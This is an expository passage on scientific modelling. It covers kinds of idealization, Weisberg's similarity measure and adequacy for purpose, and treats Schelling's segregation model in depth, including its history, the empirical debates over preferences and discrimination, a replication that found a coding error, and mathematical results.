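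Hardly any mutation is perfectly neutral, but biologists can use a model that assumes neutrality as a baseline. If a gene has changed in a way that neutral mutation would not produce, they have evidence of selection. Adding selection to the model would make it more realistic but unsuitable as a baseline.

Levins seems right that modellers must face trade-offs at some point, but his argument doesn't show that a given model has reached that point. Someone who defends a crude simulation by saying that no model can do everything still has to explain what she would lose by adding the missing detail.

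### Three reasons to distort

Modellers also have different reasons for distorting what they model, and the reason affects how long a distortion should stay in the model. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) distinguishes Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) summarizes these three kinds and proposes a fourth.

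Galilean idealization distorts a problem to make it manageable. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without air resistance, but he had no vacuum, so he studied cases with as little resistance as possible. The distortion is no longer justified once better mathematics, computers or equipment make it unnecessary. Minimalist idealization includes only the causes that make a difference. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, treats molecules as if they never collided with each other. Collisions don't affect the prediction in a thin gas, so there is no reason to add them later. In multiple-models idealization, researchers use several incompatible models because no single model meets all their goals. The US National Weather Service found that it forecast best with three models that contradict one another.

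We can't tell from the program which kind of idealization it makes. Suppose the model of the street with Christmas lights leaves out the weather. The modeller may have left it out because her computer is slow, because she thinks rain doesn't affect who puts up lights, or because a colleague has a separate model that deals with rain. If she gets a faster computer, she should add the weather only in the first case.

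Rohwer and Rice's fourth kind comes from a model of animal fights. Animals of the same species often hold back when they compete, and biologists used to explain this by its benefit to the species. John Maynard Smith and George Price asked whether selection acting on individuals could explain it instead. In the basic version of their model, hawks fight until they are injured or the opponent retreats, while doves threaten but retreat if attacked. The prize is worth *v*, and an injury reduces an animal's payoff by *c*, which is greater than *v*. Two hawks each get (*v* − *c*)/2 on average, two doves get *v*/2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets *v* while the dove gets nothing.

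If a share *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is *h*(*v* − *c*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*v*, and a dove's is (1 − *h*)*v*/2. The payoffs are equal when *h* = *v*/*c*. If the prize is *v* = 2 and the loss from injury is *c* = 8, the population settles at one hawk in four. Most animals then hold back, even though selection acts only on each animal's own success.

The model has an infinite population that reproduces asexually and meets at random. Rohwer and Rice deny that these assumptions are Galilean, because a faster computer would give nobody a reason to remove them. They also deny that they are minimalist, because the model isn't meant to capture the main causes at work in any actual species. Its purpose is to show, through a hypothetical case, that individual selection could produce restraint. Rohwer and Rice therefore call it explanatory but not an explanation. That description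 seems fair. A biologist can use the model to reject one reason for thinking that restraint must have evolved for the good of the group, but not to establish why any particular species of deer shows restraint.

### Whether an idealization must be removable

The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued in 1985 that scientists can justify an idealization by showing how to remove it. Critics such as Angela Potochnik have replied that scientists keep many idealizations permanently and make little effort to control their influence. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think the critics are right if justification requires returning to a full representation of the world. No model could meet that requirement, because nobody has such a representation. But a scientist can compare her model with something more realistic that is itself idealized.

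The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. Van der Waals's equation corrects for both:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

In van der Waals's equation, the constant *a* represents the attraction between molecules and *b* their size. As both go to zero, the equation turns into the ideal gas law. For nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, each correction is only about two parts in a thousand. If we squeeze the gas into a hundredth of the volume, the corrections grow to roughly 15 and 20 percent. So we know when the ideal gas law is safe to use, even though van der Waals's equation also describes molecules inaccurately.

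Sometimes an idealization can't be relaxed by adjusting a parameter. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later used different mathematical methods to prove that singularities occur under much more general conditions, without assuming symmetry. Luo and Chua count this as de-idealization too, because a feature of the simple model reappears in a more realistic family of models. They also count comparing a model with measurements as de-idealization.

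Their examples come from physics, but the idea also applies to agent-based models. On the invented street, nobody ever takes lights down. Suppose each lit household had a one in ten thousand chance of taking its lights down every evening. If the lights never spread beyond the original five houses, the chance that any of the five goes dark within thirty evenings is about 1.5 percent, so the idealization is justified for a study of one December. Over a thousand years, however, all five would almost certainly go dark and none would light up again, so the idealization would not be justified for a study of that length.

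Luo and Chua's weaker requirement is more reasonable than either extreme. It doesn't require a modeller to copy the world in full, but she can't defend an omission just by saying that all models omit things. She has to compare the model with something, and whether it is close enough depends partly on her purpose. Luo and Chua point out that a stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing, but not facial expressions.

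### Measuring similarity

In *Simulation and Similarity*, Weisberg tried to write a formula for when a model is close enough to its target. The formula compares their features, a method he adapted from *Features of Similarity* (1977), by the psychologist Amos Tversky. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had objected that any two things resemble each other in some respect, so no measure of similarity can be independent of context. Weisberg accepts this and therefore lets the modeller's own standards determine how much weight each feature gets.

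Tversky's best-known version subtracts the differences from what the objects share. Weisberg's formula of 2013 is instead a fraction between 0 and 1. Leaving out some coefficients, it is

similarity = *f*(shared) / [*f*(shared) + *f*(model only) + *f*(target only)],

where *f* is the weight of a set of features. The full formula treats attributes, such as the number of lit houses, separately from mechanisms, such as copying the neighbours. This allows a modeller to ignore one or the other. If she wants to know what would happen under certain rules, the mechanisms have to match, whereas for a how-possibly question Weisberg requires only matching attributes.

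Suppose that a run of the street model takes 45 evenings to light every house. A real street took 25, partly because a shop was selling lights at half price. A sociologist wants to understand how copying can spread through a street, and an electricity company wants to know when demand will rise. They might weight the features like this:

| Feature | Present in | Sociologist's weight | Company's weight |
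|---|---|---|---|
| Every house ends up lit | Both | 4 | 1 |
| Households copy their neighbours | Both | 4 | 1 |
| Lighting every house takes 45 evenings | Model only | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lighting every house takes 25 evenings | Real street only | 0.5 | 3 |
| The sale persuades some households | Real street only | 1 | 2 |

For the sociologist, the shared features have a weight of 8 out of 10, so the model scores 0.8. For the company, they have a weight of 2 out of 10, so the model scores 0.2.

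The formula makes the disagreement clear, but its score can change a lot with how features are described and weighted. If the company replaces the two exact durations with one shared feature, "lighting every house takes less than two months", and gives it a weight of 3, the score rises from 0.2 to 5/7, or about 0.7. Khosrowi, in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, objects that Weisberg never explains what sharing a feature means. The features could be identical, numerically close or sufficiently similar, and Khosrowi finds serious problems with all three readings. An idealized model may share very little with its target if shared features must be identical. Requiring only similar features makes the account circular, because similarity is what the formula is supposed to explain.

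Adding up the weights also assumes that the features matter independently, but knowing about the sale may be valuable to the company only if the model gets the timing roughly right. Most importantly, the sociologist can't tell from a score of 0.8 whether the model is good enough. She needs to know which similarities her work requires, and a model that scores well overall may still be useless to her if it lacks one of them.

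### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should assess a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which is not the same as assessing how accurately it represents its target. Accuracy often helps, but success also depends on who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. If a department must order poison on Friday, a crude model of the harbour's rats that runs in an hour might be adequate, while a more accurate one that takes six weeks to run would be of no use.

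Parker had already applied this view to climate models in 2009. She argued that when scientists compare a climate model with observations, they should test the hypothesis that it is adequate for a given task, not whether the model as a whole is true, since they know that it isn't. A model may be adequate for estimating how much the planet will warm but not for predicting rainfall in one valley. A good match to past temperatures supports its adequacy for estimating warming only if there is reason to think that a model inadequate for that task would not have matched so well.

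*Different Modelling Purposes* (Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues, 2019) probably has the most useful list of purposes for agent-based models: prediction, explanation, description, theoretical exposition, illustration, analogy and social learning. The street model could serve any of the seven. A modeller could use it to predict next year's lights, to explain last year's by arguing that copying produced them, or to describe what happened on one actual street. For theoretical exposition, she would work out what copying leads to for every value of *k*, without making any claim about real streets. She could also use one run to illustrate how a small change spreads, or treat the lights as an analogy for rumours. For social learning, the residents might build the model together to find out what they disagree about.

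These uses require different tests. Leaving out a house on the real street is a fault in a description but makes no difference to an analogy. A single striking run is enough for an illustration, but for theoretical exposition the modeller must cover the range of possibilities and be sure that the program has no errors. Edmonds and colleagues therefore insist that anyone who reuses a model for a different purpose must justify it again, and may have to rebuild it. The most tempting mistake is probably to show that a mechanism could produce a pattern and then advise a city council as if the model had predicted something.

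### Making a stated purpose binding

If we judge every model by its own purpose, it may seem that no model can be bad. Orzack and Sober had this worry about Levins's view. They feared that models with different aims would become "answerable to their own standards", and that choosing between them would be a matter of taste. Plutynski agrees that this would be a reason to reject Levins's view, but denies that his view implies it.

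She is right. One model implies that the poison will leave 150 rats in the harbour and the other that it will leave 50, and they can't both be correct, whatever their builders wanted them for. An error may not matter for someone's purpose, but it is still an error. Luo and Chua make a similar point about closeness, that the context settles how accurate a model must be and the world then determines whether it is that accurate.

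The more serious problem is that modellers can change a model's stated purpose after seeing the results. Suppose a modeller predicts that a street will be fully lit by Christmas, and it stays dark. She then says that the model was only meant to illustrate how copying works. This defence almost always succeeds, because nearly any model illustrates the idea its author built into it.

A modeller can write down the model's purpose before she sees the result, in terms specific enough that the model could fail. For example, she could write that the model will predict the number of rats in a harbour in June to within 20 percent, rather than that it will "provide insight into rats". Someone else should be able to check whether she has succeeded. The target also has to be hard to hit without the model. If the harbour has had between 140 and 160 rats every June for ten years, and nobody plans to change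 anything, a guess of 150 will do as well as any simulation.

A modeller can change her mind about what her model is for. Levins's geneticists were right to ask new questions, and a failed forecast can still make a good illustration. But she has to give up the conclusions that depended on the old purpose. If the street model is now only an illustration, the electricity company should stop basing its plans on it.

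A purpose can constrain a model and still be the wrong one. During an outbreak of plague, a model could forecast the number of rats to within one percent and still mislead the health department, because fleas carry the infection and leave dead rats for new hosts, including people. If the department killed enough rats to meet its target, it might cause more people to be infected.

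## Schelling's segregation model

The American economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether a city could become segregated through the separate choices of its households, without anyone organizing it. To study this, he could leave out almost everything else about a city, so his model has only two groups of households, a rule about neighbours and a rule about moving. It is now the usual first example of an agent-based model, although Schelling ran it by hand.

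### The rules

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, used a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. The procedure is as follows.

1. Scatter two groups of households, stars and zeros, over the board at random, one to a square. Leave about 30 percent of the squares empty.
2. Treat the eight squares around a household (fewer at the edge of the board) as its neighbourhood.
3. Choose a threshold, the minimum share of its neighbours that a household wants to belong to its own group. Ignore empty squares when working out the share.
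4. Go through the discontented households one at a time. Each moves to the nearest empty square where it would have enough neighbours of its own group.
5. Repeat until nobody wants to move.

Households don't look ahead, and they have no incomes. No seller or landlord ever turns them away.

Even these rules leave some choices to the programmer. Schelling admitted that he didn't follow an exact order of moves. In his history of the model, *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, Hegselmann (2017) adds that Schelling never specified which square a household picks when two are equally near, or what it does when no square would satisfy it.

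### Twelve households in a row

Schelling also described a version in which households stand in a line. A discontented household moves in between two others, and the rest shift along to close the gap it left. His households looked at four neighbours on each side, but two on each side are enough to show how the model works. Suppose six Xs and six Os each want at least half of these neighbours to be like themselves. Households near the ends count whatever neighbours they have. Discontented households move in order from left to right, and any that become discontented during a round wait for the next one.

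| Stage | Row | Discontented households |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X X X O X O X O X O O O | 4th, 9th |
| After the first move | X X X X O O X O X O O O | 5th, 7th, 9th |
| After the second | X X X X O X O X O O O O | 5th, 8th |
| After the third | X X X X X O O X O O O O | 6th, 8th |
| After the fourth | X X X X X X O O O O O O | None |

At the start, only two households are discontented. The O in fourth place has three Xs and one O as neighbours, and it has to pass two houses to the right before it finds a spot with two Os beside it. Its arrival there makes two households discontented that had been content before. The O on its left now has three Xs among its four neighbours, and the X on its right has three Os.

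Next, the X in ninth place moves three houses to the left. In the second round, the two households that the first move left dissatisfied move in turn, and the row splits into two blocks. No household required more than half of its neighbours to be of its own kind, but across all households the share of such neighbours rose from 57 percent (24 out of 42) to 86 percent (36 out of 42).

Weisberg calls this process a cascade. When a household moves, members of its own group lose a like neighbour in the old location, and members of the other group gain an unlike neighbour in the new one. Either change can push someone below the threshold. The move also makes the new location more attractive to the household's own group, so later moves tend to go in the same direction.

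### How much segregation, and from what threshold

Schelling's longest worked example was a row of 70 households with a threshold of one half. Twenty-six were discontented at the start. After two rounds the row consisted of six blocks averaging about 12 households, and 81.5 percent of neighbours were alike. Strictly alternating stars and zeros would have satisfied everyone except near the ends, but the households' moves didn't produce that pattern.

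On the board, again with a threshold of one half, 43 of 138 households were discontented at the start. When Schelling worked from the centre outwards, five-sixths of the zeros' neighbours ended up being zeros and four-fifths of the stars' neighbours ended up being stars, and about 40 percent of households had no neighbour from the other group. When he worked down from the upper left corner instead, that figure rose to two-thirds. The order of moves therefore affected how severe the segregation was, but it was clear in both cases.

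Schelling also tried a threshold of about one third and called the resulting segregation "slight". But the most quoted figures come from Weisberg's retelling, in which households want at least 30 percent of their neighbors to be like them.

| Version | Share wanted | Share of like neighbours at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling, row of 70 | One half | 81.5 percent |
| Schelling, 13 by 16 board | One half | About 80 percent or more |
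| Schelling, 13 by 16 board | About one third | Less than 60 percent |
| Weisberg, 51 by 51 grid | 30 percent | Usually about 70 percent |

Weisberg's version produces more segregation than Schelling's despite its lower threshold, probably partly because of rounding. A household with eight neighbours needs three like itself to meet Weisberg's 30 percent threshold, but Schelling's "about one third" required only two, which is 25 percent. Weisberg's households also move to the nearest empty square whether or not it suits them, so they may have to move again and upset more people on the way.

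Other accounts, including Clark and Fossett's *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* (2008), set the threshold at one half. Clark and Fossett write that the model leads "invariably" to complete segregation. That claim is stronger than Schelling's finding, because even in his starker run with that threshold, a third of the households had a neighbour from the other group.

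The relative size of the groups also matters. When stars outnumbered zeros by two to one and everyone wanted about 35 percent of their neighbours to be like them, the zeros' share of like neighbours rose from about one third to two thirds. So a demand that causes little segregation between equal groups can cause a good deal when one group is a minority, as is usual in real cities.

### Sakoda's earlier checkerboard

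Schelling first wrote up his models in *Models of Segregation* (1969), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. By then the social psychologist James Sakoda had been working on a similar idea for twenty years. Hegselmann found an early version of Sakoda's checkerboard model in Sakoda's 1949 dissertation at the University of California. Sakoda published the full model in 1971 in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, and Schelling's paper appeared in the next issue.

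Sakoda's standard setup has two groups of six pieces on an eight-by-eight board. Each group has a positive, neutral or negative attitude to its own members and another to the other group. For each nearby square, a piece adds up its attitudes to everyone on the board, giving less weight to those further away, and then moves to the square with the highest total. Depending on the attitudes, the pieces may form couples, mix or separate. In one of Sakoda's runs, pieces with a negative attitude to the other group and a neutral attitude to their own still formed separate clusters. Hegselmann concludes that, in a qualified sense, Schelling's model is a special case of Sakoda's.

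Sakoda was well known among computational social scientists in the 1960s and 1970s, and Schelling was not. Yet Hegselmann found only two citations of Sakoda's article in its first ten years, while Schelling's became the most cited paper the journal has published. Hegselmann found no misconduct by either man. He attributes the reversal partly to Schelling's existing fame as a strategist, since eminent scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and partly to technology. Anyone with two rolls of coins could try Schelling's model by hand. Sakoda's model was more general but harder to pass on, because moving one piece meant calculating eleven distances for every square it might go to, which was impractical without a computer.

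### Three uses of the model

Weisberg describes three ways to use Schelling's model.

One use of Schelling's model is to give a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. Many American cities are racially mixed overall but segregated street by street, and we may want to know what could produce that pattern. For such questions, Weisberg requires only that the attributes match. That seems too lenient, because a program that sorted households by colour would meet the standard and explain nothing. The rules should at least describe something people could do. Schelling's model easily meets this requirement, because people can and do move away from neighbours they don't want.

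As a how-possibly explanation, the model shows that a city can become sharply divided even if its residents don't want sharp division. Schelling warned that we usually can't infer people's motives from the overall pattern. Nor does a well-mixed city imply that its residents want to live in mixed neighborhoods. In simulations with very high thresholds, Hayes (2013) found that the households moved about frantically and stayed well mixed, which he calls "integration that everyone hates".

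The model can also answer what-if questions, which require only that its rules match those of the imagined case. Weisberg, who lives on a mixed block in South Philadelphia, imagines that everyone in the city values diversity but would feel uncomfortable, and might leave, if their own group fell below 30 percent of their block. He concludes that his block would probably become homogeneous in the long run.

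The match is incomplete because people who value diversity would presumably dislike a block where everyone was of their own group, while the households in the model are content with one. Schelling also tried households that wanted an upper limit as well as a lower one on the share of neighbors from their own group, and they formed quite different patterns. Weisberg's answer is therefore safer when applied to people who merely tolerate diversity than to people who want it.

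The most demanding use of the model is to explain segregation in an actual city. The model then has to match the city's mechanism as well as its pattern, because landlords who refused Black tenants would also produce a segregated map. We would need evidence that households moved for roughly the reasons in the model, and that those moves caused a substantial part of the segregation.

Silva-Inclán's *Schelling Index* shows how easy it is to skip this step. He fitted a model based on Schelling's to census data for Chicago and found that it needed a threshold of at least 50 percent to reproduce the city's segregation in both 2000 and 2010. He took this as some evidence that racial attitudes had not changed much. But the model includes only preferences, so preferences would explain all the segregation in it even if banks and landlords had caused part of the segregation in Chicago. The fitted threshold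 does agree with surveys of attitudes, but in that case the evidence about attitudes comes from the surveys rather than the model.

### Preferences and the segregation of American cities

Schelling did not claim to explain all of American segregation. He set aside organized discrimination, legal or illegal, and the separation of rich from poor. He wrote that his own subject might rank third after these, at least as a matter of civil rights and social equity, but that "even third place deserves attention" in so serious a matter.

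Some critics reject the model as an explanation of real segregation. In a short online note, *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model extremely beautiful but writes that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America. The case for this view is that Black families often could not choose freely where to live. Covenants in property deeds barred them from buying houses, and white residents used intimidation and violence to keep them out. From the mid-1930s, the federal government also "redlined" neighbourhoods, treating them as too risky for mortgage insurance. On Schelling's board, any household can take any empty square, so the model leaves out the forces that these critics think mainly caused segregation.

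Clark and Fossett cite surveys to defend the importance of preferences. In an early study of Detroit, researchers showed people cards depicting neighbourhoods with different racial mixes. Black respondents generally preferred an even mix, while white respondents preferred nearly all-white neighbourhoods. In Los Angeles, researchers asked people to fill in the houses around their own in an ideal neighbourhood. Sixty percent of Black respondents wanted at least three of the eight adjacent households to belong to their own group, as did 66 percent of Hispanic, 72 percent of white and 75 percent of Asian respondents.

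Even when people want evenly mixed neighbourhoods, satisfying that wish can prevent a city from being integrated. Suppose a fifth of a city's residents are Black, the rest are white, and all the Black residents live in neighbourhoods that are half Black and half white. Those neighbourhoods hold two-fifths of the population, so the other three-fifths must live in entirely white neighbourhoods.

Clark and Fossett then ran a more detailed simulation, with three groups of nearly equal size. Households gave equal weight to the quality of their housing, the income of their neighbours and the ethnicity of their neighbours. Segregation stayed low when households wanted 20 percent of their neighbours to be of their own group, but became high when they wanted 40 percent. Each group made up about a third of the population, so everyone could have 20 percent in a fully integrated city, but not 40 percent.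 Clark and Fossett accept that discrimination also causes segregation, but claim that ending it would not by itself bring integration, at least in the short run.

This is a good argument that preferences like those in the surveys could maintain segregation, but it is weaker as an account of how segregation arose, because people surveyed in the 1970s or later had grown up in cities that were already divided. Clark and Fossett say that the source of a preference doesn't affect the segregation it leads to, which is true in a simulation. But the source matters a great deal to the dispute, because if a Black family prefers a half-Black neighbourhood because it expects hostility from white neighbours, its preference is partly an effect of the violence the critics have in mind. Durlauf, McMillon and Page (2025), in *Complexity Theory and Economic Inequality*, likewise argue that laws and institutions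 influence people's preferences and beliefs as well as limiting their options.

Historical data are more relevant to the origins of segregation. In *Racial Sorting and the Emergence of Segregation in American Cities*, Shertzer and Walsh studied how white residents responded when Black migrants arrived in their neighbourhoods between 1900 and 1930, before redlining began. They estimate that white departures can explain 34 percent of the increase in segregation in the 1910s and 50 percent in the 1920s. *The Origins of Urban Segregation in the United States*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports little evidence that government action was crucial to the first segregated neighbourhoods, though it may have helped to preserve them later.

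If these estimates are roughly right, "absolutely nothing" is too strong, because white families moving away from Black neighbours is the kind of process Schelling described. But the estimates leave at least half of the increase to other causes, and private covenants and violence did not depend on the federal government. The estimates also don't show that the families who left had mild preferences. Someone who moves out as soon as one Black family arrives has a much stronger preference than a household that is content with an even mix. Schelling's result is surprising because mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but the history of white flight gives little support to the idea that mild preferences drove it.

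### What could show how much preferences contribute

A more specific prediction is a better test of the model than the mere existence of segregation. In *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, Davis, Easton and Thies (2025) compared two models from the same paper by Schelling: the checkerboard and a model in which people care only about the racial mix inside a neighbourhood with fixed borders. Economists have mostly used the second model and its idea of a tipping point, a minority share beyond which white residents leave in large numbers. If people also care about the areas next to their own, as on the checkerboard, racial change should be concentrated at the edges of existing clusters.

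Census data for more than 100 American metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000 show that most of the drastic change in city neighbourhoods took place close to minority clusters. Tipping points mattered much less than earlier research had suggested. Even near those clusters, crossing a tipping point made an average difference of only about 5 percent. This supports the checkerboard model over its rival, but not necessarily over discrimination as an explanation, because estate agents who showed Black buyers only houses next to existing Black districts would also have concentrated change at the edges of those districts.

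To separate the two, researchers need a comparison in which preferences differ but most other things don't. In *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, Bayer, Casey and colleagues compared homeowners on the same block. Some had a new neighbour of a different race next door, and others had one a few houses away. Both groups had much the same schools, local services and access to loans. Black and white homeowners alike were more likely to move if the newcomer was next door. This is direct evidence for the rule in Schelling's model, but a difference within a block can't show how much of a whole city's segregation the rule produces.

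To estimate how much each force contributes to segregation, researchers have to combine measured preferences with measured constraints. Gregory, Kozlowski and Rubinton (2022) do this in *The Impact of Racial Segregation on College Attainment in Spatial Equilibrium*, with a model that includes a racial wage gap, preferences about neighbours, and additional barriers to moving. A researcher can switch off one of these forces and see how much segregation remains.

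Clark and Fossett point out a difficulty with such calculations. Imagine a town where 50 percent of neighbours would be alike if there were neither racial preferences nor discrimination in lending. Either one alone would raise the figure to 80 percent, and both together would raise it to 85. Preferences therefore contribute 30 points if there is no discrimination, but only 5 if there is. Both figures are correct, so a single percentage for "the contribution of preferences" would be misleading. A council that wants to know whether fair lending alone would integrate the town needs the figure for preferences without discrimination, which is 80 percent. It would also need to survey people again after the law had changed, to find out whether those preferences would last once lending had been fair for a generation.

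## Why simpler models are easier to check

Weisberg states the rules of Schelling's model in a few sentences, so a reader can take them all in at once and object to any of them. Critics who complain that no landlord in the model ever turns a household away can find that gap by reading the rules, without running the model. By contrast, anyone who wants to read the assumptions of CovidSim, an epidemic simulation on which the British government partly relied in the spring of 2020, has to work through 940 input parameters and the code that uses them.

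Reading the rules is the easiest check, but it covers only the model the modeller meant to build, and the program may do something else.

### A model of scientists with a mistake in it

In a well-known case, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) asked in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* whether a scientific community does better if its members choose their research in different ways. They put simulated scientists on a 101-by-101 grid whose opposite edges join up. Each square stands for one approach to a research topic, and its height for the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, with a height of zero, but it has two hills.

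There are three kinds of scientist. Controls ignore everyone else, climb when the ground rises and otherwise wander. Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, while ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills that the community explored from 17 to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck, and that the best community probably has many followers and a few mavericks.

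In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) re-examined Weisberg and Muldoon's model, starting with a benchmark in which scientists wander at random over flat ground and climb once they reach a hill. This benchmark is simple enough that the average time for one wanderer to reach a hill can be calculated exactly, by solving 8,273 linear equations. It is 882 steps. In simulations, ten wanderers took an average of 249 steps to find both peaks, while Weisberg and Muldoon's ten controls, who also climbed hills, had taken 6,075. That was suspiciously slow. The original code, which Weisberg and Muldoon had made available, shows that the controls took so long because they stood still 98 percent of the time on flat ground.

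The followers had a different problem. Under the published rule, a follower moves to a visited square if it is higher than her own, but the programmer typed ≥ instead of >, so in the program she also moves if it is equally high. Suppose a lone follower on flat ground steps onto a new square. The only visited square next to her is the one she just left, which is as high as her own, so she steps back and forth forever.

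Weisberg and Muldoon published a plot of the followers' paths and remarked that lone followers end up following their own trail, but they mistook this for a real feature of how followers behave. The mistake is easy to make, because going round in circles is roughly what one would expect of people who only do what others have done.

Alexander and colleagues then ran the model with corrected code. The table gives the results for groups of ten.

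| Group of ten | Found both peaks, original | Average steps, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95 percent | 6,075 | 100 percent | 107 |
| Followers | 0 percent | None succeeded | 79 percent | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99 percent | 80 | 75 percent | 121 |

Adding mavericks no longer helps the followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23 percent of the hills on their own and 21 percent when 50 mavericks were present. The whole community still explores more, but only because of what the mavericks explore themselves. Grim (2019), in *Modeling Epistemology*, agrees that the model fails to support its conclusion, but adds that a different model, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, does support the view that a diverse group can do better.

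The two teams' figures for mavericks also disagree, and the followers' bug can't explain that, because those runs had no followers. So the replication settled the main question but left this disagreement unexplained.

This check was possible because the model was small enough for outsiders to calculate a benchmark, read the whole program, rewrite it and run it thousands of times. Even so, the correction did not appear until six years after the original paper. The model was also less simple than it looked. Alexander and colleagues note that this "purportedly simple model" requires a lot of detail before anyone can run it, and the published rule for controls did not make clear which "if no" belonged to which "if yes".

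Even rerunning the original code of a large program can be hard. Researchers who tested CovidSim could reproduce the results of its most influential report exactly, but only in one cloud computing environment. They could not do so with the same version on a Linux machine.

### Trying every setting

A correct program can still mislead if its results hold only for the parameter values the modeller happened to choose. The obvious way to check is to try every combination of values. With ten values for each of *k* parameters, there are 10^*k* combinations. Most agent-based models also involve chance, so each combination needs repeated runs. The table assumes 100 repeats and one second per run.

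| Parameters | Settings | Runs | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 6 | 1 million | 100 million | 3 years |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32,000 years |

More computing power helps only a little. If each parameter is tested at ten values, a thousand computers working in parallel can cover only three more parameters than one computer can in the same time. Testing every combination is infeasible for a model like CovidSim, which has 940 parameters. Even with just two values for each, the number of combinations has 283 digits.

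When a model has too many combinations of parameter values to run them all, modellers run a sample. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how Cornell University's modellers predicted infections before the university decided whether to reopen its campus in 2020. They lacked good measurements of several important quantities, so they chose a plausible range for each parameter and ran the simulation at 2,000 settings picked by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are settings and uses every slice exactly once. The settings then cover each range evenly, whereas a full grid of 2,000 settings for ten parameters would allow only about two values of each.

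But a sample can cover each parameter's range evenly and still miss important combinations. If something dramatic happens only when four parameters are all in the top tenth of their ranges, that region contains one setting in 10,000, and a sample of 2,000 settings will probably miss it.

### What mathematicians have proved about Schelling's model

A proof can cover infinitely many settings at once. In one version of Schelling's model, there are no empty houses, and a discontented household leaves the city and is replaced by one from the other group. Suppose no household wants more than half of its neighbours to be like it. A household then leaves only if most of its neighbours belong to the other group, so most of them will be like the newcomer. Each replacement therefore raises the number of neighbouring pairs that are alike. The number of pairs is finite, so the replacements must eventually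 stop. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2016), in *Unperturbed Schelling Segregation in Two or Three Dimensions*, use a similar count to show that their version of the model always stops.

Working out what the city looks like once households stop moving is much harder. *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues, 2012) gave the first rigorous answer for a model in which households follow their preferences without random mistakes. *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* (Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye, 2013) extended it to other thresholds.

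In both papers, the households live in a ring with no empty houses, and a fair coin flip assigns each to a group. A household's neighbourhood consists of itself and a fixed number, *w*, of households on each side. At each step, two discontented households from different groups swap places, provided that neither ends up with fewer neighbours like itself. The theorems apply when *w* is large and the ring is much larger than *w*.

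| Share wanted | Final state of the ring |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Almost nobody has ever moved |
| Between about 0.353 and one half | Blocks whose typical length grows exponentially with *w* |
| One half | Blocks rarely much longer than *w*², however large the ring |
| Above one half | Almost certainly complete segregation, with one block for each group |

Segregated blocks become far longer if people are more tolerant and want 38 percent of their neighbourhood to be like them instead of half. In a blog post, Elwes explains why, using a ring of 100,000 people who each have 80 neighbours on either side. If they want at least half, a great many are discontented at the start, so moves begin all over the ring and the growing blocks soon run into each other. If they want 38 percent, few are discontented, but each of them can set off a chain of departures that travels a long way before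 it meets another.

We can work out how many people are discontented at the start by treating each person's 160 neighbours as 160 coin tosses. If people want half their neighbours to be like them, about 47 percent are discontented. If they want 38 percent, about one in a thousand are, or roughly 100 people in the whole ring. If they want 30 percent, fewer than one in a million are, so probably nobody moves.

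In Schelling's own experiments, a threshold of one half produced more segregation than one third, the opposite of what the theorems show. Both results can hold because the households in his rows counted four neighbours on each side, while the theorems are about much larger neighbourhoods. Anyone applying the theorems to his board should first check that they hold there.

A grid is closer to a real city, but proofs about grids are harder and require more conditions. In their 2016 paper, Barmpalias and colleagues let discontented households change type instead of moving, which amounts to leaving the city and being replaced, and let the two groups have different thresholds. If both thresholds are below one quarter, almost nothing changes. If the less tolerant group's threshold is between about 0.365 and one half, and the other group's is sufficiently lower, the more tolerant group takes over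 almost everywhere, as one would expect, since the less tolerant households are the ones that leave. Nobody has proved what happens in the gaps between these cases.

Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2015) study equal thresholds just below one half in *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals*. They prove that single-group regions form, with sizes exponential in the area of a neighbourhood.

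Mathematicians had earlier made the problem easier by changing the model. The economist Peyton Young let households occasionally make moves that were bad for them, which makes it possible to analyse the model with standard tools. In the long run, this model spends nearly all its time in complete segregation. But *Minority population in the one-dimensional Schelling model of segregation* (2015) warns that these noisy versions often segregate very differently from the original. On a ring with a threshold of one half, for example, occasional mistakes eventually lead to two huge blocks, while the model without mistakes stops with many small ones.

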